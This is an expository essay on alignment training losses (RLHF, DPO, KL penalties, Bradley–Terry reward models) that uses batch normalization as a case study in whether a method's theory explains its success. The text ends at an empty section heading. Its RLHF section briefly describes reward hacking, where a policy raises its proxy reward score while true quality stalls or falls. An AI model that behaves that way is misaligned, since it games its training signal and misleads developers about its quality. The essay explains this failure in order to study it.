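# When the Theory Behind an Alignment Loss Does Not Explain Why the Loss Works

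## Alignment losses and the reasons given for them

In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that it behaves as they and its users want. They do this with a loss, a formula that turns the model's behaviour into a single number, which an optimizer then tries to reduce. Most of these formulas come with a derivation, which may start from a theory of human choice or from an argument about how much training should change the model. The theoretical reason that authors give for a loss is its rationale. A loss can work well even when its rationale cannot be the reason it works.

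In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on random rewards, and its score on a standard test rose by 21.4 percentage points. Training with rewards for correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points. Rewards are supposed to work by separating good answers from bad, which random rewards cannot do. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) still lists three competing explanations of the gain from random rewards.

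### What training changes

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. This makes it a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps situations to probabilities of actions. A training objective is a number, computed from the model's probabilities, that training should maximize, and a loss is the same number with its sign flipped. The optimizer computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would improve the objective fastest, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats this thousands of times.

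A loss changes a model only through its gradient, so the designer's beliefs about human preferences or safety affect the result only by shaping that gradient. Two losses with identical gradients therefore train identical models, even if the arguments for them differ.

### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began as a way to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using a three-step version of RLHF, which became standard for language models.

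The first is supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and training made GPT-3 more likely to produce similar answers.

For the second step, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Each ranking gives a set of preference pairs, in which one response to a prompt is labelled chosen and another rejected. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues then trained a reward model, a second network that outputs one score per response, to score chosen responses above rejected ones. The training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two scores determines the odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other.

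The last step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates a response to a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. The score is a proxy reward, meant to measure the quality developers care about, which is the true reward. A policy can raise its score while that quality stays flat or falls, which researchers call reward hacking.

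Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which covers recipes up to 2026, describes pipelines with many more rounds and stages than the three-step version, but treats that version as their foundation.

### The objective and the KL divergence

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy should maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

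Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is a response sampled from the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of the model frozen at the start of this step. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The objective rewards a high average score and penalizes any departure from the reference policy, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty.

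The divergence of a distribution $P$ from a distribution $Q$ is the average of $\log P(y)-\log Q(y)$ over responses drawn from $P$. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With natural logarithms,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368$$

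If the two distributions agreed, the result would be zero. The order matters, because $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ is about 0.511 for the same numbers. The version with the policy first is the reverse KL, and the other is the forward KL. They differ most when the policy stops producing B altogether, which makes the forward KL infinite but the reverse KL only 0.69. A reverse KL penalty therefore lets a policy drop responses that the reference would have given. Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course built on the textbook, explains that this penalty punishes the policy for putting probability where the reference would not.

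Now suppose that A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, increasing A's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.9 but adds a penalty of 0.368, for a net value of 0.532. The best policy gives A a probability of about 0.73, for a net value of 0.62. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty has little effect, and the best policy gives A a probability of more than 0.999.

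Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that it keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in what the policy generates. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that it makes the optimization problem well posed. These reasons lead to different predictions. Removing the penalty should lead to reward hacking if the penalty limits over-optimization, and to a model that gives much the same answer every time if the penalty preserves variety.

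### Policy gradients, offline losses and automatic checkers

The objective averages over responses that the policy itself generates, and text comes in discrete tokens, so an optimizer cannot simply differentiate through the sampling. Policy-gradient methods instead sample some responses, score them, and make each one more or less likely according to its advantage, which is how much better it scored than a baseline. Lambert reduces the core to a line of code, `loss = -(seq_log_probs * advantages).mean()`. The gradient of this loss matches, on average, the gradient that the theory requires, but the value of the loss does not approximate the expected reward. PPO gets its baseline from an additional network trained to predict scores, whereas GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each response with others sampled for the same prompt. Training on responses sampled from the current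 policy is called online training.

Offline training uses a fixed dataset. The best-known offline preference loss is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the RLHF objective. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Training computes the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and a reference policy, and pushes the policy to favour the chosen response by a wider margin than the reference does. Lambert reports that several comparisons have put online reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, but also holds that the choice among offline losses matters far less than the starting model and the data. If that is right, a good benchmark score for a new loss is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because most of the score comes from the starting model and the data.

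Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the online loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic checker. For a math problem, the checker typically returns 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. Much of the skill of DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models comes from RLVR. Many RLVR recipes drop the KL penalty, partly because a checker is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

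### From assumptions to code

Each of these methods has the same kind of derivation. Researchers make assumptions, write down an objective that would be ideal if the assumptions held, find a way to estimate it from samples, and turn the estimate into code. Any of these steps can go wrong, and RLHF has examples of each failure.

The pipeline relies on the assumption that a single score can capture how good a response is. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement is surely noise over responses of similar quality, which a single score can accommodate. But if two groups of labelers want different things, a single score can only average their preferences.

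*The ideal objective.* The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. The 0.73 above came from this formula. But the solution is the best policy only by the proxy reward, and it is chosen from all possible policies, whereas training takes a finite number of steps with one particular network. A better value of the objective also doesn't always mean a better model. During supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues saw the loss on held-out examples start to worsen after one pass through the data, but they trained for 16 passes because human ratings kept improving.

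Averaging over every possible response is infeasible, so the program estimates the average from samples. In the two-response example, drawing A gives a KL estimate of 0.59 and drawing B gives −1.61. The average over many draws approaches the true value of 0.368, but neither single estimate is close to it, and the second is negative, which a true KL divergence never is. PPO adds another approximation. It takes several training steps on one batch of responses, so after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this mismatch by reweighting, but large weights make training unstable, so it clips them, which makes the correction inexact. GRPO also uses clipping, and Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to the bias that clipping introduces, though others dispute this explanation.

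When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on preference pairs shuffled into one dataset, it overfitted within a single pass. It did not overfit when they kept the pairs from each prompt together in a batch. Only the grouping differed between the two runs; the pairs and the formula for each pair were the same. InstructGPT's final objective also includes a term that does not come from the derivation, which keeps up the probability of pretraining text. Ouyang and colleagues added this term after reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on public language benchmarks.

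A theorem about the ideal objective remains true even when a fault at a later stage makes the program optimize something else, so checking the proof does little to explain why the program works.

### What a derivation can claim

The statistician Leo Breiman, quoted in *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024), listed four things that theory offers people who work with data: comfort, insight, innovation and suggestion. Comfort is having a proof for what already worked, and insight is learning why it did. Derivations of alignment losses offer much the same things, though papers often don't say which. A paper may present a derivation as the source of the method, as a guarantee of a result, or as an explanation of an observed success. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) give examples from elsewhere in the field that show how much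 these claims can differ.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, came with speculation about sexual reproduction. Its inventors confined the comparison to a section headed "Motivation", and dropout's usefulness does not depend on the biology. The optimizer Adam came with a theorem that it converges on convex problems, those whose landscape has a single valley. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and other researchers later found the proof to be wrong, but Adam still worked. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network. Its inventors credited the benefit to a reduction in "internal covariate shift" without saying how to measure the shift. Later work suggested that this was not the cause, but by then other papers were repeating the explanation as established fact.

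The DPO derivation has three roles. It led Rafailov and colleagues to the loss, it includes a theorem about recovering the optimal RLHF policy, and it offers an explanation of why such a simple loss can replace a whole pipeline. Evidence that it succeeds in one role does not show that it succeeds in the others.

A correct guarantee may still not explain why a method works. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) examines a case from learning theory, whose classical results guarantee good performance on new data for learners that keep their models simple. Those results still hold, but large networks that fit their training data perfectly, including the noise, often do well on new data too, and simplicity in the classical sense cannot be the reason. A theorem explains a success only if its conditions hold in that case and are what made the difference. The position paper *Ideas Should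 be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) raises the question of what we should see if an idea about a mechanism is right. Sometimes we should see nothing distinctive. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) points out that losses with very different derivations may be equivalent objectives, and when they are, the trained model's success cannot be evidence for one derivation over another.

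For many purposes, a method that works needs no explanation. Adam's faulty proof, for example, did little harm to its users. But people act on explanations. An engineer who believes that the KL penalty prevents reward hacking will raise $\beta$ when hacking appears, and a researcher who believes that a loss succeeds because it copies human psychology will look for more psychology to copy. Whether they are right to do so depends on whether the explanation is correct, which is the question in all the cases that follow. Often a post hoc reinterpretation, an explanation proposed after the method was known to work, has replaced the original rationale, and it needs testing just as much.

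Guarantees also matter when safety depends on them, because developers want assurance about situations no one has tested. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves a bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best achievable. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the amount of data, so four times the data halves it. The proof requires "feature coverage", which means roughly that the data span the ways in which responses can differ. The paper warns that applying such results in safety-critical settings, without allowing for errors in the model's assumptions, could lead people to underestimate how misaligned the system is.

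## How to test whether a rationale explains a result

A rationale usually makes two claims: that the method changes some intermediate quantity, the mediator, and that this change improves the result. For example, the KL penalty is supposed to limit reward hacking by keeping the policy near the reference. A good benchmark score supports neither claim, since the method may have raised the score in another way. Five tests check the claims more directly.

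1. Measure the mediator. If the method leaves it unchanged, or moves it the wrong way, the first link fails.
2. Violate the assumption. Spoil the condition on which the rationale depends, keep everything else, and see whether the method still works.
3. Remove the ingredient. An ablation of this kind shows whether the ingredient matters, though not why.
4. Compare the method with a rival that lacks the rationale. If the rival does as well, something else can produce the same benefit.
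5. Derive a new prediction and check it. The prediction should be one that competing explanations do not share.

Researchers have applied all five tests to batch normalization. It is a network component, not a loss, but its original rationale and the explanation that replaced it have both had a decade of scrutiny.

### The covariate-shift rationale

Each layer of a neural network takes the outputs of the layer below as its inputs. Training updates all the layers at once, so a late layer's inputs keep changing while it learns. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, called this change internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training because each layer has to keep readjusting. To reduce the shift, their method subtracts each unit's average over the current mini-batch (the small group of examples used for one training step) and divides by the unit's standard deviation.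 It then applies a learned scale and offset. If a unit outputs 2, 4 and 6 on three examples, the normalized values are about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the layers below change so that the outputs become 20, 40 and 60, the normalized values stay the same.

Inception, an image classifier, needed 31 million training steps to reach 72.2 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. Adding batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million. A third version needed only 2.1 million, but Ioffe and Szegedy had also raised its learning rate fivefold, removed dropout and made several smaller changes. Without batch normalization, the same learning rate made the network's parameters grow without limit. These comparisons show that batch normalization matters and that much of its value lies in permitting other changes, but not that it works by reducing covariate shift.

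Ioffe and Szegedy offered one plot as direct evidence about the mediator, covariate shift. They trained a small digit classifier and tracked the inputs to a single "typical" unit in its last hidden layer, which stayed steadier with batch normalization than without. They also trained Inception with sigmoid units, whose S-shaped curve flattens for large inputs, so that almost no gradient passes back. The normalized version reached 69.8 percent accuracy, while the plain version never beat chance. Ioffe and Szegedy presented this as verification that reducing covariate shift lets such networks train. But normalization keeps most inputs on the steep part of the curve whether or not covariate shift does any harm, so a sceptic would have expected the same result.

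Lipton and Steinhardt class the internal covariate shift explanation of batch normalization as speculation. They also object to borrowing the name from statistics, where covariate shift means that the inputs change while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed, a narrower idea than a drift in a layer's inputs. *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) adds that such a loosely defined cause is hard to falsify. Anyone who wanted to test the rationale had to define it precisely first.

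### Noise, gradients and rival normalizations

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the covariate shift explanation in two ways. They first took covariate shift in its obvious sense, as a change in the mean and variance of a layer's inputs, and deliberately violated the assumption that these must stay steady. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, in three versions: plain, with batch normalization, and with batch normalization followed by random noise. Each unit's noise had a new mean and spread at every training step, so the distribution of inputs to the next layer kept changing.

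If batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs steady, adding noise that makes them unsteady should destroy the benefit. But the normalized network with added noise trained almost as well as the one without noise, and much better than a plain network without normalization, even though its inputs were less steady than the plain network's.

A defender of the original rationale could argue that batch normalization protects against shift. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so shifts of this size can do harm, and each normalization layer may remove some of the noise from the layers below. But this would not support the claim that the benefit comes from steady inputs, because the noisy network with batch normalization had the benefit without them.

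The second definition uses gradients. What should matter to a layer is whether changes below it alter the direction in which it ought to move. For each layer $i$, Santurkar and colleagues computed the gradient $G_i$ with every layer at its current values. They then let the layers below take their update, computed the gradient $G_i'$ for the same layer on the same examples, and defined the shift as

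$$\lVert G_i-G_i'\rVert_2$$

The measure compares a layer's gradient before and after the layers below it are updated, and it is zero when those updates make no difference to the layer. By this measure, batch normalization often increased covariate shift. The contrast was sharpest in a 25-layer network with no nonlinear units, where the two gradients agreed almost perfectly throughout training without normalization but were almost uncorrelated when it was added. The normalized network still trained far better. Santurkar and colleagues chose this definition themselves, and someone could propose another, but the rationale had already failed under both of the precise definitions available.

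"How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?" also tests variants that divide by other measures of the typical size of a unit's outputs, such as the average absolute value, instead of the standard deviation. These variants do not hold the variance fixed, and they produced larger shifts in the input distributions than a network with no normalization. Networks using them still trained about as well as those using batch normalization, and one variant did better in the network without nonlinear units.

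Other methods use no normalization layers. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes work on residual networks, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past it. Removing the normalization layers and either changing the starting parameters or adding one parameter to each shortcut gave results similar to those with batch normalization.

Ioffe and Szegedy placed batch normalization before each nonlinear unit because they expected that normalizing after it would not eliminate the covariate shift. The small test networks in Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, normalize after the nonlinear units and still trained faster than the same networks without normalization. Cohen and colleagues did not compare the two positions, so the original one may still be better, but the benefit does not depend on it.

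### A smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalization helps by smoothing the loss landscape, in which the network's parameters are the coordinates and the loss is the height. Each training step follows the gradient downhill, on the assumption that the slope stays roughly the same along the way. Where the slope changes sharply, that assumption fails for long steps. On their account, smoothing keeps gradients accurate over longer distances, so training can take larger steps.

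Measurements and theorems supported the new account. Early in training, moving along the gradient's direction changed the gradient nearly a hundred times more in the plain network than in the normalized one. The theorems compare a network with a copy that has one normalization layer inserted. They show that, under certain conditions, the insertion reduces the slope and curvature of the loss with respect to that layer's outputs. The alternative normalization methods also smoothed the loss landscape, so the new account covered cases that the old one could not.

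Some later results were consistent with this. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao, 2019) measured curvature in all directions at once. In networks without batch normalization, a few directions of extreme curvature appeared early in training, and the gradient concentrated in them. Both effects were almost absent in networks with batch normalization.

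If batch normalization smooths the loss landscape, removing it should make the landscape rougher. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) tested this in *PyHessian* on residual networks of different depths. The prediction held for networks of 32 and 38 layers, but the 20-layer network became flatter without batch normalization. They also point out that the smoothness theorem covers one layer at a time. It leaves out the interactions between layers, so it does not extend to the landscape of the whole network.

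Cohen and colleagues made a more damaging measurement. They started from a simple bowl, $f(x)=\tfrac12 a x^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. A gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1-\eta a$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $a=15$, the factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up nearer to it. With $a=25$, the factor is −1.5, so each step ends up further away. The boundary between these two cases is $a=2/\eta$, which here is 20.

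When Cohen and colleagues trained neural networks on the full dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss rose to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then hovered there. This happened with and without batch normalization. At a given step size, then, the loss was just as sharply curved for the normalized network as for the plain one, yet the normalized network still learned faster. The measure Santurkar and colleagues used, the change in the gradient along the direction of the step, also settled at $2/\eta$ in both networks.

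Cohen and colleagues then went back to the 2018 plots. One, made with a learning rate of 0.1, shows the measure staying around 20 for both networks, though more regularly with batch normalization. The clearest gap appeared in the plot for the network without nonlinear units, where Santurkar and colleagues had measured the gradient's change over a distance 30 times longer than the training step. When Cohen and colleagues repeated the measurement at the true step length, the gap disappeared. They acknowledge that the longer-range measurement may explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps.

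That possibility and the curvature differences in deeper networks are what remain of the smoothness account. They may explain why batch normalization permits high learning rates, but not why a normalized network learns faster at the same rate. The question is still open, because Cohen and colleagues worked mainly with full-dataset training and small image sets, and in ordinary mini-batch training the curvature settles less neatly at $2/\eta$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* rejects covariate shift as an explanation and introduces smoothness as an intuition, but warns against mistaking intuitions for true explanations.

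### Length and direction

Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection to smoothness in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*. They argued that smoothness improves training speed by a constant factor at best. Suppose the error after $t$ steps is $1/t$. Reaching an error of 0.001 takes 1,000 steps, and halving the error at every point, to $1/(2t)$, reduces that to 500. If the error instead halves with each step, ten steps are enough. Such a change in the rate would explain a large speed-up far better, and Kohler and colleagues looked for one.

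They found it in the way batch normalization treats a unit's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. These form a vector with a length and a direction. Since normalization cancels any overall scaling, the length of the original vector $\mathbf{w}$ no longer affects the output, and a separate learned number $g$ takes over that role. The effective weights are

$$\tilde{\mathbf{w}}=g\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{S}\,\mathbf{w}}}$$

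where $\mathbf{S}$ describes how the inputs vary together. Training can now search for the direction and the length separately.

For a simple classifier with a single unit, Kohler and colleagues proved that this changes convergence from the slow kind in the example to the fast kind. The proof works because all the points where training could come to rest lie on one line, so most of the task is finding the right direction. It requires normally distributed data and a step size that adapts during training. The split does not improve convergence in this way for ordinary least-squares regression, the simplest problem they studied. They extended the result to networks with several layers, again with normally distributed inputs, and ran experiments on real data where the assumptions may not hold.

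Weight normalization also gives some support to the length-direction account. It separates the length of the weights from their direction without using any statistics of the data, so it isn't designed to stabilize a layer's inputs. Other researchers had still found that it speeds up training in a similar way to batch normalization. This is evidence against the covariate shift explanation, but weaker evidence for the length-direction account, because the two methods may share other effects.

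One such effect concerns the learning rate. If a normalized layer's weights double, its output stays the same but its gradient halves. The step is then half as long and the weight vector twice as long, so the vector's direction turns only a quarter as much. The direction therefore moves at an effective learning rate of $\eta/\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert^2$, which changes automatically as the weights grow or shrink during training. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) reviews the work on this idea. One consequence is that weight decay, a penalty on large weights usually used to prevent overfitting, mainly controls the learning rate in these networks. Researchers were still working out the dynamics eleven years after the method appeared, in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?* (2026).

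### Why a prediction counts for more than a fit

The smoothness and length-direction accounts are both post hoc reinterpretations. Researchers already knew that batch normalization sped up training, so any explanation had to fit that fact. Philosophers of science call this accommodation and contrast it with prediction, where a theory fits data that weren't used to construct it. Some hold that only predicted data can support a hypothesis, while others hold that the distinction doesn't affect how strongly the data support it.

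Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a middle position, suggesting that accommodation is a poor method only when nothing guards against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through any ten points with different horizontal positions, so we learn little from its perfect fit about where an eleventh point will fall. We have more reason to trust a straight line that passes close to all ten, because it could easily have failed to fit them.

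Explanations in machine learning also have adjustable parts, though few of them appear as coefficients. Testing the smoothness account requires choosing a network, a definition of smoothness and a distance over which to measure it. The account fitted the data over a distance of 30 training steps but not over a single step. The boundary at $2/\eta$ leaves much less room for adjustment, because it is derived from a quadratic loss and must equal 20 at a learning rate of 0.1. A plot by Santurkar and colleagues showed a value of about 20, three years before Cohen and colleagues pointed it out. Although the data were old, the match still counts as evidence because nobody had chosen the formula to fit them.

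This reasoning depends on knowing whether the hypothesis or the result came first, and published papers can obscure the order. In *HARKing*, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", Kerr (1998) named the practice of presenting a hypothesis formed after the results as though it had come before them. Kerr cites survey data suggesting that some forms of HARKing are widespread and widely disapproved of. In *The Costs of HARKing*, Rubin compares the practice to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints targets around the bullet holes.

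Rubin nevertheless disputes the harms that Kerr attributes to the practice, and a summary of the article describes how to test a hypothesis formed after the result. Suppose Jane misses on a windy day, and we conclude afterwards that she is a good shot who can't adjust for wind. We can test this fairly by asking her to shoot again on windy and still days, and the hypothesis can pass even though we formed it after seeing her miss. Similarly, a derivation written after an alignment loss has worked may be correct, but the original benchmark score doesn't test it.

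Lipton and Steinhardt describe pressures that make the order harder to recover. Reviewers prize technical novelty, and equations help persuade them even when few people can follow the mathematics. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague advising that a paper needed more equations, and Steinhardt admits he included a theorem with little relevance to the algorithm it accompanied. Papers also bundle several changes together without ablations, which test the changes one by one. In one case they cite, published gains in language modelling were credited to new architectures but turned out to come from better tuning of training settings. Still, Lipton and Steinhardt consider an ablation neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and robustness checks or a close look at the errors may reveal more.

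### Successful theories that were false

A theory can make many successful predictions, including surprising new ones, and still be wrong about what the world contains. The philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that the history of science is full of successful theories that referred to things that do not exist. Chemists once explained burning by the release of a substance called phlogiston, and physicists explained heat as a fluid called caloric. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light assumed that the waves travelled through an ether that filled all of space. The theory implied that a bright spot should appear at the centre of a round object's shadow, which its critics thought absurd. François Arago looked for the spot and found it, but the ether does not exist.

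Philip Kitcher, Stathis Psillos and other defenders of scientific realism reply that a theory succeeds or fails in parts. Fresnel needed the idea that waves add up and cancel out to calculate where the shadow is bright, and physicists kept that idea. They dropped the accounts of what the ether was made of, which his calculation did not need. On this view, success is evidence for the parts of a theory that produced it, and Laudan's examples show only that successful theories often also contain parts that did not contribute. Critics answer that this is easy to say in hindsight, when we can label whatever survived as the part that produced the success.

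The 2015 paper on batch normalization similarly contains two arguments. Besides arguing that the method reduces covariate shift, Ioffe and Szegedy showed that scaling up a normalized layer's weights leaves its output unchanged and shrinks its gradient, which they expected to keep the weights from growing out of control. Later work on effective learning rates builds on this short calculation, but the paper mentioned it only in passing and took its title from the covariate-shift argument. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches that without batch normalization the later layers must keep adapting to changing inputs.

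Researchers who study training methods can find out more easily than historians which parts of a theory are needed to explain a result. Nobody could remove the ether from space and repeat Arago's observation. Santurkar and colleagues were able to run that kind of test on a network by making its inputs less steady and training it again.

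## The Bradley–Terry model of preferences

Reward models and DPO both rely on the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the reward of a response $y$, a labeler prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability

$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 percent chance of winning, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 percent chance. The log-odds of a preference, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, equal the difference between the two rewards. Developers fit the rewards by minimizing the logistic loss, $-\ln\sigma(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))$, averaged over the preference pairs.

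Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. It suits sports leagues, where each team plays many matches. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, works much like a league, with 130 models and more than 1.7 million votes by 2024. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts this with reward modelling, where a response usually appears in only one comparison. The reward model must predict a response's reward from its text, even for responses that nobody has compared.

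Sun and colleagues also state what the model assumes about labelers. Each response has a fixed true utility, each labeler adds a personal bias to it, and the labeler picks the response with the larger total. If the difference between two biases follows a logistic distribution, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If it follows a normal distribution, they follow a rival model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Sun and colleagues attribute the preference for the logistic version to a better empirical fit and mathematical convenience.

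### Why a consistent order is not enough

Because each response has only one reward, the model requires preferences to be transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that transitivity is also sufficient for some scalar reward to put every pair in the right order. But the Bradley–Terry model also requires the odds that A beats C to equal the odds that A beats B times the odds that B beats C. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this rule in 1955, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) explains that the whole model follows from it.

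Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 70 percent of the time. These preferences are transitive. The odds of A over B are 7 to 3, as are the odds of B over C, so under the model the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, a probability of 84.5 percent. The actual probability is 70 percent, so no rewards can reproduce all three numbers. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) makes the same objection to the Elo ratings of chess players, which also assume that odds multiply in this way. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives further examples of transitive preferences that the Bradley–Terry model fits poorly.

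The size of the violation shows up when we add the log-odds around the triangle, from A to B to C and back to A. If the log-odds are differences between rewards, every reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the sum is zero. Here it is

$$\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}+\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.3}+\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.7}=0.847+0.847-0.847=0.847$$

In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) turn this sum into a measure for a whole population of preferences. They square the sum so that positive and negative values don't cancel, then average it over random prompts and random triples of responses. They call the result triangle-curl and prove that it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, as long as no preference is completely certain. The underlying idea comes from *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*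 (2008), which warns that such inconsistencies may be a real feature of the data and not just noise.

True cycles produce larger sums. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, the sum is $3\ln 2$, or about 2.08. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50 percent for every pair. Some models can represent cycles. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

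### Three sources of error

A reward model may predict preferences badly because no scalar reward can represent them, because the network is too limited to represent the best available rewards, or because there are too few comparisons to find those rewards. The excess loss is the gap between the model's loss and the lowest loss any predictor could achieve. Wills and colleagues bound it above by a sum with one term for each cause. A larger network shrinks the capacity term and more data shrinks the sampling term, but neither affects the term for preferences that no scalar reward can represent, which is the triangle-curl divided by 24. They also prove that if all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, the excess loss is at least $\delta^2/6$ times the triangle-curl, however large the network.

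The smallest achievable gap between the model's loss and the best possible loss can be small even when it is above zero. In the 70 percent example, with each pair compared equally often, the best-fitting rewards predict 64 percent for A over B, 64 percent for B over C and 76 percent for A over C. Each prediction is wrong by about six percentage points, but the loss is only 0.008 above the best possible value of 0.611, a difference that a developer watching the loss would hardly notice.

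Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that fitting always approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences in KL divergence. They tested this on two synthetic sets of preferences, one that followed the model and one that violated it but had the same closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned rewards approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the preferences that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for those that violated it.

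On real data, the choice of comparisons can matter a lot. Pukdee and colleagues trained the same kind of reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, and accuracy on a shared benchmark ranged from 74.0 to 82.2 percent. Datasets with poor coverage of the test comparisons did worse, even when they produced large differences in reward. But this test can't measure how much the Bradley–Terry assumption reduces accuracy, because another scalar reward model supplied the test labels, and such labels never contain a cycle.

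Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) argue in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that a reward model's capacity interacts with the structure of the preferences it is trained on. A reward model first turns each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and must give the same reward to responses with the same embedding. A coarse embedding loses distinctions that labelers make, while a finer one preserves them but can reveal cycles in the preferences that no reward can fit. On ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and votes on chatbot answers, making the embedding finer reduced the error from lost distinctions and increased the error from cycles. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

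Both kinds of error exist, but the argument that a finer embedding can make the total worse is weaker. A finer embedding still allows any rewards that a coarser one allows, so with perfect fitting the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. In the two-thirds cycle, Dong and colleagues' own example, the best fit is three equal rewards under either embedding, and the total loss is the same. Where the measured total did rise, imperfect fitting is a more likely cause than the cycles.

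### Labelers who disagree

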